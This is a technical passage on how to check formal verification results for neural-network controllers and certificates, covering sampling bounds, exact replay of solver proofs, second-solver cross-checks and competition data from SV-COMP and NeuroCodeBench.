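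Simulations also often show better results than the proof guarantees. Yang and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose controller receives only the angle, and many runs that began outside the certified region also converged. These runs suggest that the controller works beyond that region, but they don't support the certificate, which doesn't cover those starting states.

### The limits of random sampling

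If violations fill one millionth of the region, a test that uses 100,000 independent, uniformly chosen samples will miss them and pass the false certificate with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 0.90.

If every sample passes, the number of samples also gives an upper bound on the fraction of the region that violates the condition. If that fraction is p, N samples all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of p ≈ 3/N. For 100,000 passing samples, the bound is 0.00003, thirty times the fraction in the example. Lowering it to one millionth takes about three million samples.

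The bound holds only for independent samples and only for the distribution they come from. States along one trajectory depend on each other, so a thousand clean runs count as a thousand samples, however many time steps they contain. They show, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of starting states lead to a violation. If each run lasts three seconds and uses a one-millisecond step, the thousand runs evaluate the controller network three million times in total. If the same number of evaluations tested the inequalities at independent random states and found no violation, the bound on the fraction of violating states would fall to one millionth.

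In higher dimensions, one millionth of a region's volume can contain the states that matter most. In a six-dimensional box where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, the states with every coordinate within 0.1 of zero fill 0.1⁶ of the volume, which is one millionth. The corners, where every coordinate lies within 0.1 of a limit, fill another millionth. A hundred thousand uniform samples will probably miss both.

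Violations are sometimes found near corners of the state space. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) describes a test of a network that predicts how a system moves. The verifier certified 99.03% of the domain and returned 29 counterexamples, but these came from only two inputs, both near a corner. According to the paper, training data often under-represent such areas. Because a search can return the same input repeatedly, it also makes sense to remove duplicates before counting violations.

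The states that violate a barrier condition can form a set with zero volume. Suppose a system has two coordinates with ẋ = 1 + u and ẏ = 1 − u, where u is the control, and is safe while both coordinates are at most 0. The barrier function h = max(x, y) is a small ReLU network, since it equals y + ReLU(x − y). Where x is larger, a sufficiently negative u stops h from rising, and where y is larger, a sufficiently positive u does. On the line x = y, no single u works for both coordinates, so the condition fails. Random samples almost never land exactly on that line, so a sampling test of whether some control satisfies the condition will almost certainly find no violation. But x + y grows at rate 2 whatever u is, so the system must eventually become unsafe. Simulation is the better test here, because any sufficiently long run leaves the safe set.

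### Published certificates that later work called into question

Few later studies have produced a violating state for a neural certificate that had passed verification. In the best-documented case from recent comparisons, the later study found a fault in the verification but reported no violating state.

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), by Wu, Clark, Kantaros and Vorobeychik, includes an example of a planar aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, with six state variables. They meant to verify every state whose largest coordinate in absolute value lies between 0.1 and 1. Yang and colleagues read the code and found that it applied the lower limit to the smallest coordinate instead, so it checked only states in which all six coordinates were at least 0.1 away from zero.

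The faulty region covers 0.9⁶ of the box, or about 53%, so the verifier never examined nearly half the intended states. The unexamined states include every one in which the aircraft is level and motionless but displaced from its target. A trajectory also has to cross the unexamined strip whenever any coordinate changes sign gradually, so restricting the claim to the examined states would not fix it.

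This is an encoding error. Step 1 of the procedure would have caught it quickly, because ten random states from the intended region would have had about a 99.8% chance of including at least one that the solver's constraint left out. Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the faulty region when they compared speeds. Their verifier took 217 seconds on it, and the original verifier took 1,935.

The error was in code released by 10 December 2023 and was corrected in the 29 December version. When Yang and colleagues ran the corrected program with the right region, they could not get it to finish training on the aircraft. This removes the evidence for the certificate but doesn't prove that the original controller was unstable, or even that its V violated a condition.

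Yang and colleagues also write that Chang's method struggled beyond two dimensions, and cite reports of errors and failures to reproduce its results. The appendix contains an error in the six-dimensional ducted fan example. As printed, the equations and controller make the fan accelerate downwards at the supposed equilibrium. That problem disappears if the second control is read as a correction to the thrust needed for hovering, but the vertical motion near the origin is then ÿ = (y + 4.94ẏ)/11.2, which pushes any height error further from zero. Reversing the sign of one thrust term makes the motion stable, so the most likely explanation is a misprint. A simulation of the printed equations would fail whether or not the original certificate was valid, so it is better to replay the certificate from the code.

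In the remaining case, the certificate was not a neural network. Chang and colleagues compared their pendulum result with a polynomial Lyapunov function found by *sum-of-squares* optimisation, which ensures that polynomials are non-negative by writing them as sums of squares. They report that this function passed the solver's complete check, but they also show many simulated trajectories that start inside its region and escape. Both can't be true of the same controller, equations and level set, because no trajectory can leave a level set on which V is falling. The simulations may have used the learned controller instead of the polynomial's own, or the plotted region may have extended beyond what the solver checked. Counting the escapes as a refutation would require rerunning the simulations with the polynomial's own controller and evaluating V̇ along each trajectory.

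## Replaying solver results in exact rational arithmetic

When a search finds no violation, one can still check the solver's reasoning. Some solvers record their reasoning steps, and a checker can repeat them with exact fractions. For linear constraints, the record can be a short list of numbers.

### Multipliers that prove a contradiction

Write the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v lists the unknowns, each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one constraint, and b holds the right-hand sides. Farkas' lemma states that exactly one of these is true:

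- some v satisfies every constraint;
- there is a list of multipliers y, none of them negative, with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results cancels the unknowns and leaves 0 ≤ yᵀb, which is false because yᵀb is negative. Adding true inequalities with non-negative weights can't produce a false one, so no v satisfies all the constraints.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, gives a small example with two neurons whose outputs z₁ and z₂ are each at most 1/8, so their sum cannot be 1/3 or more. To certify this, the constraints z₁ ≤ 1/8, z₂ ≤ 1/8 and 1/3 ≤ z₁ + z₂ are each multiplied by 1 and added, which gives the contradiction 0 ≤ 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/3 = −1/12. A checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the unknowns cancel exactly and that the remaining constant is below zero. An infeasible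 system with d unknowns always has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, however many constraints there are.

When a violation is a strict inequality, a certificate can refute only part of it. In another of Gokavarapu's examples, the claim is z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/2, so any sum above 1/2 violates it. The Farkas certificate refutes only sums of 7/12 or more, so it doesn't rule out sums between 1/2 and 7/12. Gokavarapu rules these out by deriving the claim directly. The inputs satisfy x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, and the neurons satisfy z₁ ≤ x₁/4 and z₂ ≤ x₂/4. Adding a quarter of each input constraint to the two neuron constraints gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/2. Replaying a certificate should therefore include comparing the violation it refutes with the original claim.

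### A contradiction created by rounding

Suppose x, y and z must each be at least 1/3, and their sum must be at most 1. These constraints have exactly one solution, in which all three equal 1/3. A solver that rounds 1/3 up to 0.3334 and gives every constraint the multiplier 1 gets

0 ≤ 1 − 3 × 0.3334 = −0.0002,

and answers UNSAT. With exact fractions, the same multipliers give 0 ≤ 1 − 1 = 0, which is true, so the checker rejects the certificate. No other multipliers would work either, because by Farkas' lemma a system with a solution has no such certificate.

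The checker has to start from the original constraints. If the export script wrote 0.3334 into the file, an exact checker would read 1667/5000, find the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/5000 and accept it. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a checker can read network weights without loss unless an earlier step printed them to a few decimal places. For example, the 64-bit number nearest to 0.1 is exactly 3602879701896397/2⁵⁵.

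Rounding can also invalidate the certificate of a correct result. The constraints x ≥ 1/2 and 3x ≤ 1 contradict each other, and the multipliers 3 and 1 prove it by giving 0 ≤ −1/2. If the solver stores the 3 as 2.9999999, x doesn't fully cancel and the sum still contains 0.0000001x. A strict checker then rejects the certificate, even though UNSAT was the right answer. Rounding the multiplier to 3 repairs the certificate. In larger systems, one can identify the constraints whose multipliers were clearly nonzero and solve for those multipliers again in exact arithmetic.

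### Marabou's proof tree

For neural networks, the record must also include the case splits on ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* describes how the verifier Marabou stores the splits and multipliers in a proof tree.

Its worked example is a network that computes

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, y = ReLU(b₂).

The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ between −1 and 1. The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree has three leaves:

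- The first ReLU is off, so b₁ ≤ 0. The multiplier −1 turns the first equation into −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0. The left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it can't be zero.
- The first ReLU is on and the second is off. Then y = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.25 without any multipliers.
- Both are on, so f₁ = b₁ and b₂ ≥ 0. Combining the equations gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2.

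Marabou's multipliers apply to equations, so they may be negative. The unknowns don't have to cancel, because each has a lower and an upper bound, and the checker only has to confirm that the largest possible value of the left side is below zero. The certificates therefore tolerate small errors. In the last leaf, the combination multiplies the first equation by −2. If rounding changed this multiplier to −1.999, a small multiple of b₁ would be left over, but the left side would still be at most −1.999.

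Solvers also tighten bounds as they work, often thousands of times. Storing a proof of every step would take too much memory, so Marabou keeps two lists of multipliers for each variable, one justifying its current lower bound and the other its upper bound. Some deductions depend on the shape of the ReLU and can't be justified this way. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is also at most 5. Marabou stores these deductions as lemmas, each with the name of the rule that produced it.

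To check a tree, a program

1. confirms that the query at the root is the one the user asked;
2. confirms at each split that the two branches are the two halves of a ReLU in the query, and updates the bounds;
3. checks each lemma against a fixed list of permitted rules;
4. combines the equations at each leaf and tests whether the largest possible value is negative.

Most of a verifier's complexity comes from choosing splits and searching for multipliers. The checker doesn't have to do either, and it doesn't need division.

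### Bad proofs of true results

The 2022 study tested this on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Testing four properties per network gave 180 queries, and Marabou returned UNSAT for 113. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to its running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the queries.

A checker written in C++ rejected 77 of the proofs' more than 1.46 million leaves, or about one in 19,000. A single rejected leaf leaves a proof incomplete, so 16 of the 113 queries (14%) lacked a fully checked proof. Most of the 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many, and the paper suggests that its equations may have been numerically awkward from the start.

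The general-purpose solver cvc5 showed that all 77 leaves that failed the check were UNSAT, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou had reached the right answer on these leaves but recorded faulty multipliers.

A failed replay therefore calls for some diagnosis before anyone withdraws the claim:

1. Find the leaf that failed and see by how much. A leftover coefficient of 10⁻⁷ suggests rounding in the multipliers.
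2. Round the multipliers to simpler fractions, or solve for them again exactly, and repeat the check.
3. If that fails, give the leaf's linear constraints to an exact solver. It will return either valid multipliers or a solution.
4. Test any solution against the ReLUs that the leaf had not yet split. If it satisfies them all, it is a counterexample to the claim, and the next step is to run it on the real network. If it breaks one, split the leaf on that ReLU and continue.

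The C++ checker used floating-point numbers, so it could have rejected a good leaf or accepted a bad one among the million that passed. The study re-examined only the leaves that failed.

### A verified exact checker

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced that checker with one that uses exact arithmetic. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could run the checker and prove it correct in the same language. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the query has no solution.

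The proof needs two main facts. The first is the half of Farkas' lemma that makes a certificate trustworthy, which is that valid multipliers and a solution can't both exist. The checker doesn't need the other half, that every infeasible system has multipliers, because if that were false, the checker could at worst reject something true. The second fact is that each split covers every case, so any solution of a parent node is also a solution of one of its children. This rules out the checker error from the opening list of failure classes, where a missing branch hid the counterexample.

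They tested the checker on two groups of queries, one about a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts collisions between vehicles and the other about a robot controller with 32 ReLUs. The times are averages per query.

| Queries | Proofs checked | Marabou solving | C++ checker | Imandra checker | Rejected by either checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s | 0 |
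| Robot navigation | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s | 0 |

The paper reports a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times, which is the time for exact checking divided by the time for solving. Solving and then checking therefore takes about 5.6 to 5.8 times as long as solving alone. The Imandra checker is roughly 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first group and 900 times slower on the second. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing data in lists, which suit proofs better than speed, but they haven't measured how much each contributes.

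*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint from the same project, reports worse figures of about 106 seconds per proof on 90 robot-navigation queries, against 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. The 2025 results supersede these.

It is encouraging that the checker rejected no proofs, but these were fairly easy ones. The test left out the 50 of Marabou's 506 proofs that were 5 megabytes or larger. The researchers also switched off the ReLU lemmas, which Marabou needs to handle larger networks. The Imandra program can read these lemmas, but the 2025 soundness theorem doesn't cover them. The program can therefore check a proof from Marabou's normal settings in exact arithmetic, but without the full guarantee.

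### Making the proofs smaller

Much of a long proof may be unnecessary, since a solver records facts before it is clear whether the proof will use them. Isac and colleagues trace which facts each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. They then use one of two procedures to try to remove some of the remaining dependencies. Their best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but Marabou took 7% to 20% longer to run.

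Nobody has to trust the program that does the deleting. If it removes something essential, the checker will reject the shortened proof, so a bug in that program can waste time but can't make the checker accept a false claim.

A 37% reduction would bring proofs of up to about 8 megabytes under the 5-megabyte limit in the Imandra test, and an 82% reduction would bring proofs of up to about 28 megabytes under it. However, the deleted facts probably include many of the ReLU lemmas that were excluded from the Imandra test, so the savings may not carry over to proofs recorded without them.

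### Sums of squares

Polynomial Lyapunov functions and barrier functions need a different kind of certificate. To prove that a polynomial p is never negative, an engineer can write it as p = mᵀQm, where m is a list of simple terms such as 1, x and x², and Q is a symmetric matrix. If Q is *positive semidefinite*, meaning it has no negative eigenvalue, p is a sum of squares and so is never negative. A semidefinite solver searches for Q, usually in floating-point arithmetic, and commonly stops once its errors fall below about 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸.

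That tolerance can hide a false claim. Take p(x, y) = x² + 2xy + (1 − 10⁻⁹)y², whose matrix is

Q = [[1, 1], [1, 1 − 10⁻⁹]].

The smaller eigenvalue of Q is about −5 × 10⁻¹⁰, well within the tolerance, so a solver could report that Q is positive semidefinite. But p(1, −1) = −10⁻⁹, so the claim is false. The violation can grow with larger inputs, and p(100,000, −100,000) is −10.

An exact check needs only ordinary elimination. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves 1 − 10⁻⁹ − 1 = −10⁻⁹ on the diagonal, and a negative entry there means Q is not positive semidefinite. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1, so the entry becomes 0 and the matrix passes. In 64-bit arithmetic the entry is negative, but a program that ignores values smaller than 10⁻⁸ in magnitude will still accept the matrix.

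Solvers also return matrices that are almost right for claims that are true. To show that x⁴ − x² + 1 is never negative, use the terms 1, x and x² with the matrix

[[1, 0, a], [0, c, 0], [a, 0, 1]].

The coefficients match only if 2a + c = −1. Suppose the solver returns a = −0.7500003 and c = 0.4999998. These give −1.0000008, so strictly speaking the matrix belongs to a slightly different polynomial. The remedy is to round a to −3/4 and then calculate c from the equation, which gives exactly 1/2. Elimination on the new matrix produces

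x⁴ − x² + 1 = (1 − ¾x²)² + ½x² + (7/16)x⁴,

and anyone can confirm this by multiplying out.

Rounding works here because the smallest eigenvalue of the corrected matrix is 1/4, far larger than the changes of less than 10⁻⁶. It is less reliable when the polynomial touches zero. For x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which is zero at x = 1, the only valid choice is a = −1 and c = 0. If the solver returned a = −0.9999999, c would have to be negative (−0.0000002). Rounding a to −1 fixes this example, but if the only valid entries were irrational, no rational values would work and a true claim would fail its replay. Lyapunov functions always touch zero at the equilibrium. Placing the equilibrium at the origin and leaving the constant term 1 out of m usually deals with that zero.

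One can also require in advance that every eigenvalue of Q exceed the largest correction that rounding might make. In *Validating Numerical Semidefinite Programming Solvers for Polynomial Invariants*, Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2016) use a related test, which they call padding, to check whether a valid solution exists near the one the solver returned.

### Whole-number constraints

In a mixed-integer program, some unknowns must be whole numbers. Verifiers such as MIPVerify use these programs to represent the on and off states of each ReLU. Farkas multipliers alone can't always prove that such a program has no solution. For example, no whole number x satisfies both 3x ≥ 1 and 3x ≤ 2, but x = 1/2 does, so no Farkas certificate exists.

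VIPR is a certificate format that adds the missing kinds of step, rounding and case splits. Since x is an integer, 3x ≥ 1 gives x ≥ 1/3 and therefore x ≥ 1. Likewise, 3x ≤ 2 gives x ≤ 0. Adding these two bounds gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. The format also allows splits into cases such as x ≤ 4 and x ≥ 5, and any constraint derived in both cases holds in general. A checker verifies each derived constraint in exact arithmetic, so checking time grows with the number of branches and extra constraints the solver used. The solver has to write the certificate while it runs, because its final answer doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct it.

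### A Lipschitz bound of zero

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make a certifier by Leino and colleagues accept classifications that were not robust. They developed their own certifier to avoid such faults, and Murray later tested it under floating-point execution.

One of the three was rounding, which made the older program calculate the Lipschitz bound L as 0 for networks with very small weights. In one such case, the verified program gave 7.2761 × 10⁻¹². The margin must exceed L × ε, where ε is the size of the permitted change, so with L = 0 any positive margin passes, however large ε is. With the verified bound and ε = 0.3, the margin must exceed about 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so a margin of 10⁻¹² would fail.

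In 32-bit arithmetic, a weight of 10⁻²³ can be represented, but its square, 10⁻⁴⁶, is too small and becomes 0. An attacker can create weights this small without changing what the network does by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next. In exact arithmetic, the halving and doubling cancel, so L stays the same.

The other two faults were programming errors. One also made L far too small when the weights were small. After Tobler and colleagues used the halving trick on a digit classifier, the older certifier reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. They then found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified as robust. The second bug made the certifier accept any output with equal scores, even though the margin is then zero.

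Exact arithmetic alone wouldn't have made the older method sound. It used the *power method* to estimate how much each layer can stretch its input, and those estimates approach the true value from below. For a layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, the true stretch is 2, but the power method starting from (1, 1) gives 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. Tobler and colleagues used *Gram iteration*, which is safe to stop early because its estimates approach the true value from above. For the same layer, it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

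Numbers in exact calculations can grow very long, so the verified program cuts them to 16 decimal places at each step and adds a proven bound on what it cut off. Calculating L took about 20 minutes for a network that classifies clothing images and hours for one trained on CIFAR-10. After that, each classification took about 8 milliseconds. On handwritten digits, the program certified 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the older, less strict program. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices and vectors as axioms, which an audit for assumed steps would list.

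### Errors that an exact replay confirms

An exact checker takes its constraints as given, so it can't detect a mistake made in producing them. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording a proof, and in the 2022 version the proof didn't cover this step. If the simplification wrongly narrowed a bound, every leaf of the proof could still pass the check. Desmartin and colleagues leave a similar gap, since their theorem starts from a table of equations and bounds, and they leave connecting that table to the network file and the user's property for future work.

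Case A shows how an encoding error survives. Marabou's proofs cover piecewise-linear networks, so they can't handle the sine in the pendulum's equation directly. But suppose both networks in case A use ReLUs. Within one leaf the slope of V is constant, and V̇ is then a linear combination of θ̇, sin θ and u. A checker can treat sin θ as another unknown and give it rational bounds. With the slopes used earlier, 42 for the angle and 1 for the speed,

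V̇ = 34θ̇ + 19.62 sin θ + 40u.

Consider a leaf where θ̇ ≤ 5, sin θ ≤ 0.15 and the exported network gives u ≤ −4.5. The solver needs to show that V̇ ≥ 0 is impossible there. The multipliers 34, 19.62 and 40 for the three bounds, and 1 for the supposed violation, give

0 ≤ 170 + 2.943 − 180 = −7.057.

This is a valid Farkas certificate, and exact replay accepts it. However, the export script dropped a torque limit. With that limit, u is −4, the last term is −160 and the total is +12.943, so there is no contradiction. The checker would have rejected these multipliers if it had received the right bound on u.

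A wrong statement, such as the 30-radian limit, also passes the replay. The replay does not detect execution gaps either, because it covers exact real arithmetic and not the rounding in the deployed network.

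## Running a second, independent solver

Exact replay needs a record of the solver's reasoning. If the solver returned only UNSAT, as in case A, an engineer can run a second solver on the problem instead. How much evidence the second answer provides depends on the input that solver receives.

### Three ways to ask again

The quickest way to re-check a result is to send the same file to another solver. A *fresh encoding* takes more work, because someone has to write the formula again from the original network and equations without looking at the first version. In *witness validation*, the first tool outputs evidence, such as a loop invariant, which a separate *validator* program checks.

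Suppose again that the export script in case A dropped the torque cap, so that V falls in the exported formula but rises on the real machine when θ = 3 and θ̇ = 5.

| Design | What the second tool receives | Its correct answer in case A | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same file | The exported formula | UNSAT again | Solver error |
| Fresh encoding | A new formula built from the original network, the equation of motion and the requirement | A counterexample | Solver error, encoding error, and a wrong statement if the second engineer starts from the requirement |
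| Witness validation | V, and either the exported formula or the original network | UNSAT from the formula, a counterexample from the network | Solver error, and an encoding error only if the validator builds its own encoding |

An error in a shared file can make every solver agree. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, describe one in NeuroCodeBench, their collection of C programs for testing software verifiers on neural-network code. In version 1.0, some of the input bounds in two lunar-lander programs had lost their exponents. No input satisfied the bounds, so no run could violate the property, and every correct verifier should have answered "safe".

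Neural-network solvers usually read two files, the network in the ONNX format and the property in the VNN-LIB language. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a proof therefore covers the ONNX translation, not the network the engineer trained. In the version of VNN-LIB they describe, the engineer also has to negate the property by hand, and a mistake there affects every solver that reads the file. ONNX has no formal semantics, and its documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence, so two solvers may interpret the same network differently. Running both on the same file does test for this.

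### Writing the problem afresh

Before running a solver on a fresh encoding of case A, the second engineer can compare the torque and V̇ from both encodings at random states. If the uncapped torque exceeds the limit in 3% of the region, the chance that none of 200 independent states falls in that part is about 0.2%.

The new version must also cover every state the old one did. The original question concerns a ring of states from radius 0.2 to radius 6, but neural-network verifiers mostly take linear limits on their inputs. The engineer could use the square where |θ| and |θ̇| are at most 6 and leave out the small square where both are below 0.14. The small square lies inside the ball of radius 0.2 that the original question excludes, so an UNSAT result would cover the whole ring. If she left out a square of half-width 0.2 instead, she would miss states in its corners that the original claim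 covers. The large square includes states outside the ring, so a violation at (5, 5), at radius 7.07, wouldn't refute the original claim.

Re-encoding case B from the engineer's sentence, using ordinary integers, immediately shows that the statement is wrong. The solver can return a counterexample with a previous command of 100, a request for 0 and d = 5.

A tool can also convert one kind of verification problem into another. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes turning C programs into sequential circuits so that hardware verifiers can check them.

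Two correct encodings can give different answers if they use different arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a neural-network function that divides x by 1 + |x|. It never decreases as x grows in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because the computer rounds the second denominator up. A solver that uses real numbers should therefore prove that SoftSign never decreases, while one that models 32-bit arithmetic should find a counterexample. The researchers also saw results change when they translated problems from a neural-network competition into C. For two of the 208 problems with known violations, none of the recorded counterexamples worked on the C version.

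### Choosing the second tool

Compare the two tools on five points, and prefer a pair that differs on as many as possible.

- **Algorithm.** In case A, the first solver was dReal, so a tool that bounds the network's output and splits the region would be a good second choice.
- **Arithmetic.** Check whether each tool uses real numbers, exact fractions or the machine's own format, and whether it rounds safely.
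- **Parser.** Two solvers that read the file with the same library will misread it in the same way.
- **Preprocessing.** Many tools simplify a problem before solving it. If both call the same simplifier, switch it off in one of them.
- **Code ancestry.** Look for shared solver libraries and shared origins.

Shared code is easy to check for in software verifiers. In *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, a report on the latest edition of an annual competition, Beyer and Strejček (2026) list 20 libraries and frameworks that at least two of the tools share. Tools with different names can also have a common origin. The three best tools at proving that C programs have no integer overflow, UParalizer, UAutomizer and UTaipan, all belong to the Ultimate family. Another verifier, PeSCo, prints many of the same error messages as CPAchecker, the tool it builds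 on.

Two solvers with no shared code can still give the same wrong answer if they were built with the same compiler. A bug in GCC, a widely used C compiler, once made the SAT solver MiniSat report a satisfiable problem as unsatisfiable, and it could have affected an unrelated solver built with that compiler too. Separately written programs can also contain the same mistakes, which further weakens agreement between solvers as evidence that their answer is correct.

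It is best to set the time limit before the first run. SV-COMP allows a verifier 15 minutes of processor time per problem. Cutting the limit doesn't filter out wrong verdicts. In Manino and colleagues' tests, almost all of them arrived within seconds, while correct ones were spread over the full 15 minutes.

The plan should specify in advance that "unknown", a timeout and a crash all count as no evidence. If the second solver confirms 12 of 20 certificates and times out on the other eight, the report should read "12 confirmed, 8 not re-checked", because "no disagreements" would be true but misleading. The plan should also name the second solver, because trying several and reporting only the one that agrees biases the result.

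### Eight verifiers on problems with known answers

Estimating how far a second verifier can be trusted requires problems with known answers. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has 912, 450 safe and 462 unsafe, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues established most of the answers by construction or by testing every possible 32-bit input. For 125 safe problems, they had to rely on earlier neural-network verifiers, but none of the wrong verdicts below concern those problems.

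They ran the 2024 versions of eight verifiers for up to 15 minutes per problem.

| Verifier | Correct "safe" | False "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | False "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 898 |
| CBMC | 66 | 0 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 875 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 903 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 0 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 853 |
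| Pinaka | 44 | 0 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 0 | 27 | 12 | 864 |

Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false "unsafe" verdicts, which are only false alarms. The other 10 were false "safe" verdicts, or unsound acceptances, all from PeSCo. PeSCo returned only 34 "safe" verdicts, so 29% of them were wrong.

All ten involve networks that the researchers built from logical formulas. Such a network can reach the forbidden output exactly when its formula is satisfiable, so calling an unsafe network "safe" is equivalent to answering UNSAT for a satisfiable formula.

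CBMC's 121 false alarms seem to come mostly from how it handles mathematical functions. For most calls to C's mathematics library, CBMC lets the function return any number, sometimes within a range. For example, it limits a cosine to between −1 and 1 but doesn't tie the value to the angle. It therefore checks runs that can't happen, and reports a violation if one of them breaks the property. This errs on the side of caution, because if all the runs CBMC checks are safe, the real ones are too.

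The researchers then added the source code of these functions to the programs. With code from the MUSL library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25, but PeSCo's false "safe" verdicts rose from 10 to 27, more than its 19 correct ones. CBMC also raised false alarms on programs that call no mathematical functions. The researchers ran some of these programs on the inputs CBMC had reported, and the outputs didn't violate the property.

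### A false "safe" that lasted two years

The worst results came from old versions of ESBMC, a verifier that Manino and colleagues help to develop. On the same 912 problems, the 2022 version gave 584 "safe" verdicts, of which 234 were wrong. The group traced the jump in wrong verdicts to a faulty implementation of *k-induction*, a method that proves a property by showing that it holds for the first k steps and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds for the next. Nobody noticed the bug until NeuroCodeBench 1.0 provided problems with known answers.

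A second verifier could also have exposed it. CBMC correctly reported violations in 305 of the 462 unsafe programs, and the 2022 ESBMC wrongly passed 234 of them. Those two counts total 77 more than 462, so at least 77 programs must be in both sets. For each of those 77, CBMC supplied a full counterexample that an engineer could have run. By the same arithmetic, CBMC would also have raised a false alarm on at least 21 programs that ESBMC had correctly passed. Either tool can be wrong when they disagree, but running the counterexample on the real program often shows which one is.

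This comparison uses a later version of CBMC, so it doesn't show what an engineer would have seen in 2022. Newer versions aren't always better. ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts in 2024, ten false "safe" verdicts in 2025 and none in 2026, when it also solved only half as many problems correctly as the year before. A report that two tools agree should name the exact version of each.

### Handing the invariant to a validator

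Checking a result is easier for a second tool if it receives the first tool's invariant. A file that records this invariant is called a *correctness witness*. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), which defines a common format for verification tasks, describes validation as the same task as verification, but with the witness to help. It also warns that a witness can contain unsound information, so the validator can't assume that the witness is correct.

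For the earlier loop that counts up from 0 in twos and never reaches 7, a validator can quickly confirm the witness "n is even". If the witness is only "n ≠ 7", which isn't inductive, the validator has to find "n is even" itself. If it succeeds, its confirmation rests on its own proof, but it may run out of time. SV-COMP cut the limit for checking correctness witnesses from 15 minutes to 5 in 2026, to encourage witnesses that make validation much easier.

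In most C categories that support these witnesses, a verifier earns points for a proof only if at least one validator confirms it. The organizers know the expected answers, so they can also count correct answers that no validator confirmed.

| 2026 category | Verifier | Correct and credited | Correct but unconfirmed | Unconfirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overflow | UParalizer | 6,700 | 22 | 0.3% |
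| No overflow | UAutomizer | 6,669 | 59 | 0.9% |
| No overflow | UTaipan | 6,572 | 56 | 0.8% |
| Forbidden code never runs | CPAchecker | 8,053 | 365 | 4.3% |
| Forbidden code never runs | ESBMC-kind | 7,273 | 2,456 | 25.2% |
| Forbidden code never runs | Symbiotic | 4,080 | 207 | 4.8% |

The rates cover reported violations as well as proofs. The overflow figures are easier to interpret because every answer there needed a witness. In the second category, proofs about arrays, floating-point numbers and heap data earned credit without one, so the unconfirmed share looks smaller than it should. ESBMC-kind gave no wrong answers in that category, yet 2,456 of its answers went unconfirmed, so a missing confirmation is weak evidence of error.

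Some of the confirmations behind the overflow rates, which are above 99%, may not be independent. UAutomizer is also a validator, and the rules accept confirmation from any validator, so the program that wrote a witness, or a closely related program, may have confirmed it.

Validators also accept bad witnesses. UAutomizer wrongly confirmed 11 of the 74,061 correctness witnesses it settled. MetaVal, which took part in fewer categories, wrongly confirmed 17 of the 38,102 it settled about forbidden code. Beyer and Strejček caution that these counts aren't fully objective. For most witnesses, the "right" answer is decided by a vote in which at least two validators gave an answer and at least 75% of them agreed, so a mistake that most of them share would count as correct.

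Witness checking is also missing where it would help most. Among the medal-winning tools, all the wrong proofs that the results list under a specific category concern memory safety, concurrent programs or Java, where no correctness witness was required. One concurrency tool, iekke, had 22 wrong proofs. These problems may be harder, so the pattern doesn't prove that witness checking prevents errors. The competition also has no correctness witnesses for its floating-point category, which leaves out most neural controllers written in C.

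### Invariants proposed by a model

Beyer and Strejček note that witnesses make it possible to use imprecise methods, such as machine learning. The confirmation rates above come from verifiers' output, so they may not carry over to invariants written by a language model.

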